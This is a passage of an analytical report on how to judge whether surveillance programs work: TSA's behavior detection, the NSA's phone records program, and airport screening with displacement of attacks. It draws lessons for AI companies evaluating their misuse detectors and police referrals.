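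A second part of the study looked at which signs predicted high-risk outcomes among 247,630 passengers whom officers had picked out since 2006. The contractor reported that 14 of 41 signs did. When GAO reanalyzed the data, 18 signs were associated with a higher chance of at least one high-risk outcome and 20 with a lower chance of at least one. The data had too many errors to support firm conclusions. They also covered only passengers whom officers had picked out, so a sign that didn't predict outcomes among them could still distinguish them from other passengers. AI companies will have the same problem if they study only accounts their software has flagged.

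### Officers and airports that disagreed

If the signs of danger are real and officers can recognize them, two officers watching the same line should pick out roughly the same people. TSA had not tested whether they do. At 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, individual officers picked out between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, with an average of 1.6. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers were not involved in any referral during those two years.

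The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else the auditors examined. Orlando recorded 6,981 referrals between January 2011 and April 2012, while Atlanta, which has far more passengers, recorded 601. TSA suggested that airports might differ in their mix of passengers or in how readily local police responded. This is plausible, but TSA couldn't supply the data to check it. A direct test would be to show many officers the same video and count how often they agreed. TSA planned to do this in 2014, seven years after it made SPOT a national program.

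Pressure to produce referrals may have contributed. TSA investigators at Newark found no formal quota, but officers widely believed that more referrals led to promotion. The investigators concluded that one manager had directed some profiling of passengers, and TSA fired the manager. TSA later told supervisors that performance appraisals shouldn't depend on high numbers of referrals or arrests.

### What a sound study would look like

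The auditors and the outside experts who had reviewed the study suggested several repairs. The table combines them with the standard practice they cited.

| Problem in the SPOT study | Sound version |
|---|---|
| The same officers chose passengers and screened them | One team chooses, and another screens without knowing why |
| The groups had different chances of meeting the police | The same rule for both, such as calling the police only when a search finds a serious item |
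| Most random passengers traveled in summer | Both groups come from the same checkpoints at the same times |
| Local managers volunteered their airports | The researchers draw airports at random from all those with SPOT |
| Monitors arrived late | Monitors visit every site in the first weeks |

A study of a similar program in another country shows why the groups may also need to be matched on appearance. Passengers whom officers had chosen for their behavior were more likely than randomly selected passengers to face further questioning by airport security. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with people who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the earlier result came more from profiling than from reading behavior.

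### Beating random selection is a low bar

SPOT would have missed nearly all terrorists even if the most favorable result, 52 times better than random, had been correct and had applied to them. In fiscal year 2012, officers picked out about one passenger in 17,600. A terrorist 52 times as likely as the average passenger to be picked out would have had a 52 in 17,600 chance, or 0.3%.

The same calculation works for any monitoring program. The number of times by which a program beats random selection is its lift, and

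recall = lift × share of everyone who is flagged.

SPOT would have needed a lift of almost 6,000 to catch a third of terrorists while stopping so few people. A suicide bomber may show far more fear than someone with a forged passport, and DHS could use this to defend so high a lift. But then a study of forged passports can't show how well officers would recognize a bomber.

### The audits and the end of the program

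In 2012, the DHS Office of Inspector General set out to determine whether SPOT screened passengers objectively and cost-effectively. Its auditors had to change their objective because TSA had no measurement system they could use to answer the question. TSA had not assessed the program's effectiveness. It counted finds such as prohibited items and undeclared currency but had not established how finding them served SPOT's goals. TSA accepted all six of the office's recommendations but insisted that the program was effective, citing the comparison with random selection as proof.

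In November 2013, GAO recommended that TSA limit funding for behavior detection until it had scientific evidence that it worked. GAO reviewed four analyses covering more than 400 studies of lie detection, which found that people judge correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If observers recognize lies and truths equally well, and half of a group is lying, a person they judge to be lying is only about 1.08 times as likely to be lying as the average person in the group.

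DHS rejected the recommendation. It argued that most of this research involved trivial lies in laboratories, that SPOT looked for fear and stress as well as lies, and that removing one layer of security could weaken the others. The first objection has some merit, since a student lying to a researcher risks almost nothing. But GAO replied that some of the studies included serious cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The second objection would require DHS to show that frightened passengers are more dangerous than calm ones, even though many harmless people are afraid of flying or of missing their flight.

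The auditors wrote that the data couldn't establish whether SPOT's signs worked, so they had not shown that the program was useless. They rightly argued that after ten years and $900 million, TSA should have to prove that the signs worked.

The DHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations in 2014 after TSA wrote a strategic plan and improved its data checks. The office's *Verification Review of Transportation Security Administration's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques* (2016) reported that TSA had spent $1.5 billion on the program through 2015 and had introduced new performance measures but not yet fully assessed them. Those measures covered how TSA deployed its officers, how efficiently they worked, and how promptly and accurately they kept records, but would not have shown whether the officers could recognize a dangerous passenger.

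TSA also shortened its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave congressional auditors 178 sources to support the new list. In July 2017 the auditors reported that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for any sign on the list, and that the other three supported eight of the 36. By then, TSA was already closing SPOT as a separate program and moving its roughly 2,660 officers to ordinary checkpoint work. TSA officials said the funding recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier staff cuts, according to the later notes on GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

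### Quiet Skies and the test of stopping an attack

Another TSA program, Quiet Skies, selected passengers for extra screening using rules about things like their travel patterns. Air marshals secretly watched some of them in airports and on flights. In 2020, the DHS inspector general faulted TSA for not measuring the program's outcomes. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, ended it in June 2025 and said it had never stopped a terrorist attack. Critics of the NSA's phone records program made a similar complaint.

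A useful program could fail this test. Suppose one attacker passes through US checkpoints every five years, and a program would catch 30% of them. In ten years it would have two chances, and the probability of missing both would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A worthless program would miss both, so ten years without a catch should make us only somewhat more doubtful that a program works.

The program might also deter would-be attackers from ever coming to the airport. GAO agreed with TSA that deterrence is hard to measure. But a decade without attacks is weak evidence that a program works, because attacks are rare with or without it.

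When nobody can observe a program's benefit, its estimated value can depend on assumptions. In 2012, TSA calculated SPOT's return on investment by assuming harm on the scale of one September 11 attack, or $50 billion, every year. SPOT cost about $200 million a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing 0.4% of that harm. If such an attack happened once in 50 years, SPOT would have to prevent 20% of the harm. The auditors found that TSA had not properly supported its assumption about frequency.

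It is fairer to require evidence about things that happen often enough to measure. Without waiting for an attack, TSA could have tested whether officers agreed with one another, whether they did better than random selection in a blinded study, and whether they noticed undercover testers. A program that failed these tests would probably not stop a bomber either.

### A blinded comparison for AI companies

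An AI company could run this kind of study much more easily than TSA. It could hide from its reviewers why they were reading an account, and it wouldn't have to physically search anyone.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and its fraud detector flags 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. The company takes 1,000 flagged accounts and 2,000 accounts drawn at random from all users. It removes the flags, mixes the accounts together and gives them to reviewers who didn't build the detector. They find fraud in 300 of the flagged accounts (30%) and four of the random ones (0.2%). The detector's lift, the ratio of those two rates, is 150, so its recall is 150 × 0.1%, or 15%. The detector does much better than random selection but still misses about 85% of the fraud. With only four fraud cases in the random sample, a recall of anywhere from about 6% to 55% would be consistent with the results, so a real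 study would need a larger random sample.

If the reviewers had known which accounts had been chosen at random, they might have skimmed them and found two frauds instead of four. That carelessness would have doubled the estimated recall to 30%, and the company would have wrongly concluded that its detector was better.

Blinding will never be perfect, because a flagged conversation often looks alarming. But the company can give reviewers the same amount of account history for both groups and draw both groups from the same weeks. It should also count only the offense the detector is meant to find. If a detector for planned violence flags a user who turns out to be reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, that shouldn't count as a success, just as arrests over immigration status shouldn't have counted as successes for SPOT.

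The study would intrude on privacy, since staff would read the conversations of people nobody suspected of anything. A few thousand accounts would add little to the number that companies already review, and removing names would reduce the intrusion.

A random sample of accounts would be much less useful for planned violence. If one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, a sample of 2,000 will almost certainly contain no such user. The company would need a proxy, such as a stated wish to hurt a particular person, and would have to find out separately how often people who write such things go on to attack someone.

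## The NSA's phone records program

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had a list of terrorism cases in which it said its surveillance had helped, whereas TSA could not name a terrorist its behavior detection officers had caught. In 2014, an oversight board examined the NSA's cases that involved Americans' phone records and asked what the records had added to each. The same question could test OpenAI's claim that its referrals to police disrupt violent plots.

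### What the NSA collected

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001, and from 2006 it did so under court orders based on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. According to *Statement of David Medine* (2014), testimony to Congress by the oversight board's chairman, the orders covered nearly all the call records of certain US phone companies. Each record typically gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

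Before analysts could look up a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then see every number within three "hops" of it, meaning its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If every number has 100 contacts and none overlap, three hops reach about a million numbers.

The FBI could already demand a suspect's call records from a phone company with a subpoena or a national security letter, neither of which needs a judge's approval. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes three advantages of the NSA's database. Searches gave results almost instantly, while a demand to a company could take days. The database went back five years, while companies had to keep records for only 18 months. It could also show indirect links. If a suspect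 often calls his cousin, investigators without the database may see no reason to examine the cousin's calls, and so never learn that the cousin also talks to a known bomb-maker.

The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents. Intelligence officials then compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which surveillance had "contributed to a success story". The list covered both the phone records program and a separate program that collects the emails and calls of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of another law.

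### How the board tested the list

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency whose five members come from both parties. It had access to classified documents and briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and could ask follow-up questions about individual cases. It let the agencies correct factual errors in its draft but did not show them its conclusions about the program's effectiveness.

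Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records program. For each one, the board tried to establish how the records had helped and whether investigators could have got the same result with more targeted methods. It sorted the benefits into seven kinds. The counts add up to more than 12 because some cases fit more than one kind.

| Possible benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ruling out a US link to a foreign suspect or plot | 5 |
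| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealing that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A group of experts appointed by President Obama had reached a similar conclusion the month before.

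The board had stronger evidence for some of its judgments than for others. In most of the cases, the FBI had obtained the same information by other means, which the board could check in the files. In a few, the NSA supplied something new, and the board concluded that ordinary methods could probably have produced it. That conclusion is weaker because it relies on a guess about what investigators would have done, and they might not have thought to ask for the information.

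The negative verdict is more convincing because of how the cases were chosen. The agencies were defending the program, so they had good reason to list its best results. If the phone records made little difference in those 12 cases, they probably made little difference in the rest. A favorable verdict on such a list would be weaker evidence, because a program can produce 12 good results among thousands of useless ones.

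### The plot against the New York subway

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. On September 6 and 7, the NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching him around the clock.

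Zazi arrived in New York by car on September 10. The police stopped his car, and an imam told him that investigators had come asking about him. He later said that he and his associates gave up the plot because they knew the government was watching. He flew home on September 12. Two days later, agents searched three apartments in Queens and found bomb components. The FBI arrested Zazi on September 19.

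The NSA had searched its phone records early in the investigation and sent the FBI a report on calls from Zazi's phone. It later sent more leads. None of them identified his associates in New York or the apartments. The only concrete result was a previously unknown phone number for Adis Medunjanin, one of the plotters.

The phone number was new to the FBI, which already knew of Medunjanin's connection to the plot. The speed of the database made no apparent difference either, since the FBI did not arrest him until January 2010. The board also saw no sign that finding the number had required five years of records or several hops.

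A list of successes could honestly include this case, because the authorities stopped a real plot and the NSA searched its phone records during the investigation. But intercepted emails revealed the plot, and the bombing would almost certainly have failed even without the phone records. Because the list combined two surveillance programs, a reader could easily credit one with what the other had done.

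### The one suspect the program may have found

In 2007, the NSA told the FBI about an indirect link between a phone in San Diego and a number in Somalia associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI identified the user of the San Diego phone as Basaaly Moalin and reopened an old investigation of him. In 2013, Moalin and three others were convicted of providing money to al-Shabaab.

This is the strongest case for the program, because the tip prompted the investigation. The board still doubted that the program was decisive. The number was already connected to other open FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it themselves. The NSA was also tracking the Somali number and might have found the link without collecting everyone's records, though the board accepted that ordinary methods could have been slower or less likely to succeed. None of the four men was accused of planning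 an attack.

### The program that replaced it

In 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Under the replacement program, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get records connected with a particular suspect. The FBI expected the new program to be at least as useful as the old one.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the replacement program in 2020. The program had cost more than $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. The NSA called that number "extremely low" and said it would expect thousands or tens of thousands from a program of similar length and cost.

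A count of reports measures output, so even a large number would not have proved that the program was useful. The FBI, which had received all 15 reports, later checked them against its own information. Eleven repeated what was already in its files, and two repeated information it had obtained through other legal demands. Only the remaining two contained new information. The FBI used one to check a person and decided not to investigate. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

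| What remains at each step | Number | Cost of each, at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | 15 | $6.7 million |
| Reports with information not already in FBI files | 4 | $25 million |
| Reports with information the FBI had not obtained in another way | 2 | $50 million |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 1 | $100 million |

Even the last row may overstate the program's contribution, because the report that prompted the investigation also contained relevant information from another source. The board did not publish the subject of the investigation or its result. If the investigation prevented a bombing, the program was well worth the $100 million, but opening an investigation does not by itself prevent an attack.

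The NSA and the FBI knew of no feedback given at the time on whether any of the 15 reports had been useful, although the reporting system let readers give it. The reports also mixed call records with other intelligence, so the board could not tell from them alone what the program had contributed. In some cases the two agencies had to work that out together afterward.

The NSA found that phone companies were sending it inaccurate records. It could not separate the bad records from the good, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the program. It ended the collection in early 2019 by letting its last court order expire, citing these problems, the cost and the program's limited intelligence value.

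### The value of ruling out a threat

Two of the five board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the 2014 recommendation to end the original program. Cook thought the majority had put too much weight on whether the program had prevented a particular attack, because a tool can also help investigators understand an enemy, confirm other intelligence or decide which suspects to pursue first. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the program, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

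Cook's objection is most persuasive for the five cases in which the records suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no link to the United States. A quick search that lets 50 agents drop a false lead and work on a real one is useful, even if nobody can point to an attack it stopped. The majority accepted that this had value but doubted that it justified collecting the whole country's phone records.

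The value of a negative result depends on how likely the search was to find a link if one existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign suspect has an accomplice in the United States. If the database would reveal 95% of such accomplices, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 0.6%, and the agents can reasonably move on. If it would reveal only half of them, the chance is still about 5%. The NSA told the board in 2019 that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole network, because people also communicate in other ways. A search that found nothing was therefore weaker reassurance than it might have seemed.

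The same applies when police ask an AI company whether a suspect discussed an attack with its chatbot. Finding no such discussion is informative only if the company has probably identified all the suspect's accounts. Even then, the suspect may have used another company's chatbot.

### The insurance argument

Some officials told the board that the program was like a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a break-in or a fire. Similarly, Brand wrote that the main benefit of the records was that they would be available immediately in an emergency, and that their usefulness might not be clear until the country faced another large plot.

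This is a reasonable argument about rare disasters, and the lack of a past success doesn't refute it. But a homeowner knows what a fire policy will pay and can test a burglar alarm by opening a window. The NSA likewise needed some evidence that its program would work in an emergency. It also had to compare the program with the cheaper method it already had, asking the phone companies for a suspect's records.

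The board replied that the program had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square. These misses are better evidence about the program than a decade without attacks would be, because in each case there was a plot to detect. A program that gave warning of 80% of plots would have less than a 1% chance of missing all three, while one that gave warning of 30% would miss all three about a third of the time. The misses are therefore strong evidence against the program being very effective, but only weak evidence against it being modestly useful.

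Defenders of the program also argued that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000, the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but did not know he was calling from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. Brand thought the phone records could have been instrumental in stopping the attacks.

The majority answered convincingly that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked US phone companies for any calls to or from it. The CIA also knew about Mihdhar and his US visa but had not told the FBI or put him on a watchlist. The bulk database would have made it easier to find him, but someone would still have had to recognize that the calls mattered and pass the information on.

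### A British review that reached a different answer

In 2016, the British government asked David Anderson, the country's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to assess four bulk surveillance powers: intercepting communications, acquiring records of them, hacking equipment and holding large sets of personal data. Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) used about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies. His team also read internal documents and questioned some 85 officials, partly on whether other methods could have produced the same results.

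In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, found a proven operational case for three of the powers. He found the case for the fourth, bulk hacking, "not yet proven" because the agencies had never used it. The review accepts that other techniques could sometimes have done the job, but says they would often have been slower, more dangerous, more intrusive or less effective, or would have needed more staff and money.

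The difference is partly due to the programs themselves. Anderson argued that Britain's power to acquire communications records was different in nature from the NSA's and that there was much evidence of its value. He pointed out that the US board had approved of the Section 702 program, which closely resembles British bulk interception. In a second report in 2014, the board found that Section 702 had helped uncover previously unknown plots and had contributed to more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism. So the board was not simply hostile to surveillance, and its approach could lead to a favorable finding.

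The two reviews also used different standards. Anderson asked whether the powers were useful and whether the alternatives were worse. His instructions left Parliament to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The US board weighed the benefits against the loss of privacy. It considered only counterterrorism, while Anderson's cases also included cyber defense, organized crime and child sexual abuse. A program that saved investigators three days without changing the outcome of any case could do well in Anderson's review and badly in the board's.

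The agencies chose the case studies Anderson reviewed, which weakens a favorable verdict more than an unfavorable one. His team's access to internal documents and officials reduces this problem, and his conclusion is probably right for many of the cases he saw. But the case studies can't show how often the powers produced nothing.

### A protocol for an AI company's successes

A company that says its monitoring prevents attacks should start by listing every case it counts as a success. For each, it should record the date it contacted the police, exactly what it told them, and where the lead came from. If another company or a worried relative supplied the lead, the company's own monitoring deserves less credit.

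An outside reviewer should then put the questions to the police who received the information, because the company doesn't know what the police already had in their files.

| Test | Question for the police | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| New | What did you know about this person and the threat before the referral? | His sister had reported the same threat a week earlier |
| Timely | Did the information arrive while you could still use it? | You had already arrested him |
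| Decisive | What did you do differently because of it, and how did that change the result? | You were going to search his home anyway |

The reviewer should check the answers against dated records, because investigators may be reluctant to admit that they missed something. The third question will always involve some guesswork, so two people should judge each case independently, and "unclear" should be a possible answer. Cases in which a referral helped the police rule someone out should have their own category, with an estimate of the time saved.

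AI companies may do better on the first test than the NSA did, because an AI company is sometimes the only one to have seen a threat, whereas the FBI could get phone records from other sources.

The reviewer should also examine a random sample of all the company's referrals, including those it doesn't claim as successes. Suppose a company has made 800 referrals and lists 60 of them as successes. The police confirm that 35 of the 60 contained new information, 25 of those 35 arrived in time, and six of those 25 were decisive. The reviewer also draws 200 of the 800 at random and finds five decisive ones, which suggests about 20 in total. Because the sample contains only five, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about seven to 46, but the company may well have had successes it never heard about.

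The sample would also show how many referrals led the police to someone harmless, which a list of successes leaves out. The reviewer should send the questions within a few months of each referral, while the officers still remember what they knew and why they acted.

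## Airport metal detectors and the shift to other attacks

The board that reviewed the NSA's collection of phone records had to judge, case by case, what investigators would have done without them. Hijackings of US planes were once common enough that researchers could instead compare their number before and after a security measure began. From January 5, 1973, US airlines had to screen all passengers and their carry-on bags for weapons, using devices such as metal detectors. Hijackings fell sharply, but researchers later found that other kinds of terrorist attack had risen.

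### The fall in hijackings

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), the economist William Landes counted 124 hijackings of US aircraft from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts, and only 11 from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 93 in the later period, so screening seems to have prevented about 82.

That estimate assumes hijackings would have continued at the same rate, which is doubtful. Governments tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and some problems then ease without help. By the end of 1972, 18 hijackers had demanded a ransom and a parachute, and only one had got away with it. Landes thought this record alone was enough to discourage others.

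An interrupted time series uses a projection instead of assuming a constant rate. Researchers count events in equal periods, such as quarters, for several years before and after a change. They fit a model to the earlier periods, including the trend and anything else that affects the count, and project it forward to estimate what would have happened without the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the real count and the projection.

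Landes used a similar method. He modeled hijackings up to the end of 1972 using factors such as the share of hijackers caught, the length of their sentences and the number of flights. He projected the model forward, assuming the share caught stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. The model predicted between 52 and 71 hijackings, or 41 to 60 more than took place.

He also tested the idea that hijacking was a worldwide fad that was ending anyway. Hijackings outside the United States fell too, from 174 to 56. If US hijackings had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 40 (124 × 56 ÷ 174).

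| Assumption about what would have happened | Expected hijackings | Actual | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1968–1972 rate continues | 93 | 11 | 82 |
| Landes's model | 52–71 | 11 | 41–60 |
| The same proportional fall as abroad | 40 | 11 | 29 |

All three comparisons suggest a real effect, but the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest. The last estimate may be too low because airports in other countries were also installing metal detectors.

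The metal detectors' share of the effect is harder to determine. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) identified six major policies against hijacking that began within two and a half years. Three of them started within about a month of each other in early 1973: the metal detectors, an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers, and a rule that put police at every passenger checkpoint. The study had to treat these three as one policy because the data couldn't separate their effects. It found no effect from an August 1972 rule about searching passengers who fit a behavioral profile, a forerunner of TSA's behavior detection.

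### The rise in other attacks

Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not see whether people who gave up on hijacking switched to other attacks. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied several kinds of attack together and tested six policies. They used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country. The data came from ITERATE, a database that records the date, place, type and casualties of each incident from news reports.

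The researchers used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, so they could detect whether one type tends to rise when another falls. For each policy, they added a variable that switches on when the policy begins and estimated how much each type of attack changed at that point.

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. According to Bocchino's University of Alabama article, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, so the total number of incidents did not change. He and Sandler also found that stronger defenses at US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but led to more assassinations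 of officials elsewhere.

The net effect on all attacks shows whether a measure reduced terrorism or only changed its form. It also affects the cost of each attack prevented. Landes estimated that screening cost $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking it prevented, depending partly on how much credit went to the agreement with Cuba. If half of the would-be hijackers had carried out another attack instead, the cost per attack prevented would be twice as high, and if all of them had, screening would not have reduced the total number of attacks.

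Even then, screening could have reduced the harm. A hijacked airliner may hold more than 100 hostages, while a kidnapping often has one victim, so a shift from hijackings to kidnappings could put far fewer people in danger. A shift to bombing crowded stations could put more people in danger. Estimates of the net effect should therefore include the number of victims as well as the number of incidents.

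### Hijackers without an alternative

Whether screening pushes hijackers toward other attacks depends on what they want. In 1969, 96% of US hijackers were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. Kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped them get there. Many of the hijackings that screening prevented were probably of this kind and were not replaced by anything as dangerous. The one-for-one substitution that Enders described applies to terrorists, who were a minority of hijackers.

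Dugan and colleagues compared terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings using 826 attempts around the world from 1947 to 1985. After the early 1973 policies, the rate of non-terrorist hijackings was about 63% lower than their model predicted without the policies. The estimated fall for terrorist hijackings was 47%, but there were so few cases that the data fit anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. The researchers concluded that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings, which is too strong because their own test found little evidence that the effect differed between the two groups.

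Research on ordinary crime also suggests that displacement is often incomplete. Sometimes crime even falls in places or among groups that a prevention measure did not target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Hijacking may have worked partly this way. Dugan and colleagues found that several successful hijackings close together led to more attempts, so preventing one success may have prevented some imitations.

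### The Campbell review

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a review of existing research on terrorism, supported by the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. The reviewers found more than 20,000 documents, but only 354 seemed to discuss an evaluation of any kind. They examined 80 of these more closely and found 21 that made at least a weak attempt to connect a program with a result. Ten of the 21 used at least a moderately rigorous design, but the reviewers set aside three of those, which were medical studies.

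That left seven studies. Some of the rejected documents called a program effective without testing it. Others described how a program ran or reported whether people thought it worked. Most of what AI companies publish about their monitoring would have been rejected for the same reasons.

Five of the seven studies covered airport screening. The review combined their results as the average change in the number of events per period, usually three months.

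| Outcome | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All results combined | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The last row is an average of many separate results, so it doesn't mean there was one fewer attack per quarter. Some of the results overlap, so the same fall in hijackings can appear several times. Some also count all attacks, while others count only events in which someone died or was wounded. To find the net effect, researchers would have to add up the changes in categories that don't overlap. Lum and colleagues warn that their combined figures are only illustrative.

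The evidence also comes from a narrow group of researchers. Four of the five screening studies share authors and draw mostly on the same chronologies of terrorism. The fifth, by Landes, measured only hijackings. Some displacement probably occurred, but its size is much less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

The other measures in the review did no better. Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats had no clear effect on attacks. After the US bombed Libya in 1986, attacks rose in the short run by about 15 per period, with a confidence interval from 3 to 27. None of the seven studies evaluated intelligence gathering like the NSA's.

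The reviewers planned an update for 2007, but the published version lists only a minor wording change in 2009. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention methods, still relies on the review. It rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but notes that the combined effect on all attacks was not significant and that the studies did not cover measures introduced since 2001.

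### Introducing a fraud detector in stages

Researchers studying the metal detectors had to accept the dates governments had chosen. An AI company can choose when and where to start using a new detector, which allows a better comparison. It should avoid releasing a new model or changing its ban rules at the same time, or it will have trouble telling which change had an effect, as Dugan and colleagues did with early 1973.

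For romance scams, the company should introduce the detector in stages based on where the victims live. The "Date Bait" scammers worked in Cambodia but targeted men in Indonesia, so a detector introduced according to the user's location would protect people in other countries. The company could instead choose ten countries at random from a list of 20, apply the detector first to scams aimed at people there, and add the other ten countries six months later. It would then compare monthly fraud complaints to police and banks in the two groups, because changing how it counts bans would not affect those complaints.

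In an invented example, each group of countries has 1,000 complaints a month before the detector starts. Without the detector, complaints in each group would have risen to 1,050 a month.

| Group | Complaints before | Expected without the detector | Complaints after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on | 1,000 | 1,050 | 900 |
| Detector not yet on | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
| Both | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 |

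The detector removes 150 scams a month from the first group, but 50 of them move to the second, so it prevents only 100. The company sees 900 complaints in the first group and 1,100 in the second, and might conclude that the detector prevents 200. That estimate is double the true effect because the displaced scams raised the count in the group the company was using for comparison.

To catch this, the company should use several years of earlier complaints to project the total for both groups. It could also compare countries where the same gangs could easily find new victims with countries where they don't speak the language. If complaints rise only in the first kind, displacement is a likely reason. The company should count complaints about other types of fraud too, in case romance scammers switch to fake investments.

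The detector's effect on complaints may be too small to see. If scammers use the company's chatbot in 2% of scams, and the detector stops half of those, complaints will fall by 1%. In a country with 1,000 complaints a month, that is ten complaints, while chance alone commonly moves the count by about 30. A study that found no change would be weak evidence about whether the detector works. Pooling data from many countries over a longer period would help. It would also help to count only complaints that mention websites, phone numbers or bank accounts the company has linked to banned users, though gangs can change these.

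Delaying a useful detector leaves some people unprotected for longer. The delay is hard to justify for a detector that finds children in danger, but easier to justify for a fraud detector whose benefits are uncertain, particularly if the company would have introduced it gradually anyway. The design also wouldn't work for mass shootings, which are too rare for a few months of data to show a difference.

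### Where banned users go

No public study appears to have measured what people do after an AI company bans them. The closest evidence comes from Reddit, which has closed whole discussion forums. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites research on two rounds of closures. About 15% of the affected users left the site or became inactive after one round, and about 20% did after the other. Most therefore stayed on Reddit, and the figures don't show whether the rest moved to another site.

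*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements* (2025) used an interrupted time series to study one place displaced users might go, a forum for people trying to leave misogynist online movements. After Reddit banned two forums associated with those movements, about 46 more users from one and 21 more from the other posted in the recovery forum than the model predicted. The increases are small, but they show that displacement can be good for people.

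An AI company can search its own service for second accounts, but it needs other companies' data to find out whether banned users have moved to a rival. The companies could give an independent body scrambled versions of the phone numbers and payment details of a sample of banned users. The body would report how many started using another service within, say, three months, and how many of those broke that service's rules.

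It would also need a comparison group, because people often change models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses account records from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. Only about 5% of the accounts that tried a model were still using it in the twelfth week, whether or not its weights were downloadable. Many banned users would therefore have stopped using the model even without a ban. A staged introduction provides a comparison group, because the company can later run the detector on stored conversations from countries that didn't have it yet and see what the scammers there did in the meantime.

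OpenRouter's records could show a banned user moving to a downloadable model that OpenRouter offers, if the user had an account there before and after the ban. They can't show someone running the model on their own computer, and download counts don't show who uses a model or for what. Police who seize a scam center's computers could record which models they find and when the scammers installed them. Former workers could say whether the replacement model was worse and how much it slowed them down.

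## Estimating how much abuse remains by random sampling

Most chatbot misuse goes unreported, so researchers can't count it the way they could count hijackings, which make the news. A company that wants to know how much misuse remains has to look for it. Social media companies do this by drawing a random sample of what people see and having reviewers label it. This lets them estimate prevalence and, with one more step, recall.

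### From counting removals to sampling views

Social media companies at first mostly published counts of what they took down. YouTube (2021) reported removing more than 83 million videos and 7 billion comments between 2018 and April 2021. Facebook also published its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its own systems found before a user reported it. For hate speech, that rate had passed 97% by 2021. The rate leaves out violating content that Facebook never removed, so it doesn't measure recall. If the company removed 1,000 hateful posts and found 970 of them itself, the rate would be 97% whether 50 or 50,000 other hateful posts stayed up. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this problem and called prevalence its most important metric.

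To estimate prevalence, Facebook (2019) samples views and has people label the content. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. Sampling views also captures content that Facebook removed too late, had not yet reviewed, wrongly left up after review or never noticed. Facebook compared the method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

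Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these recent figures, as shares of all views:

| Type of content | Platform | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
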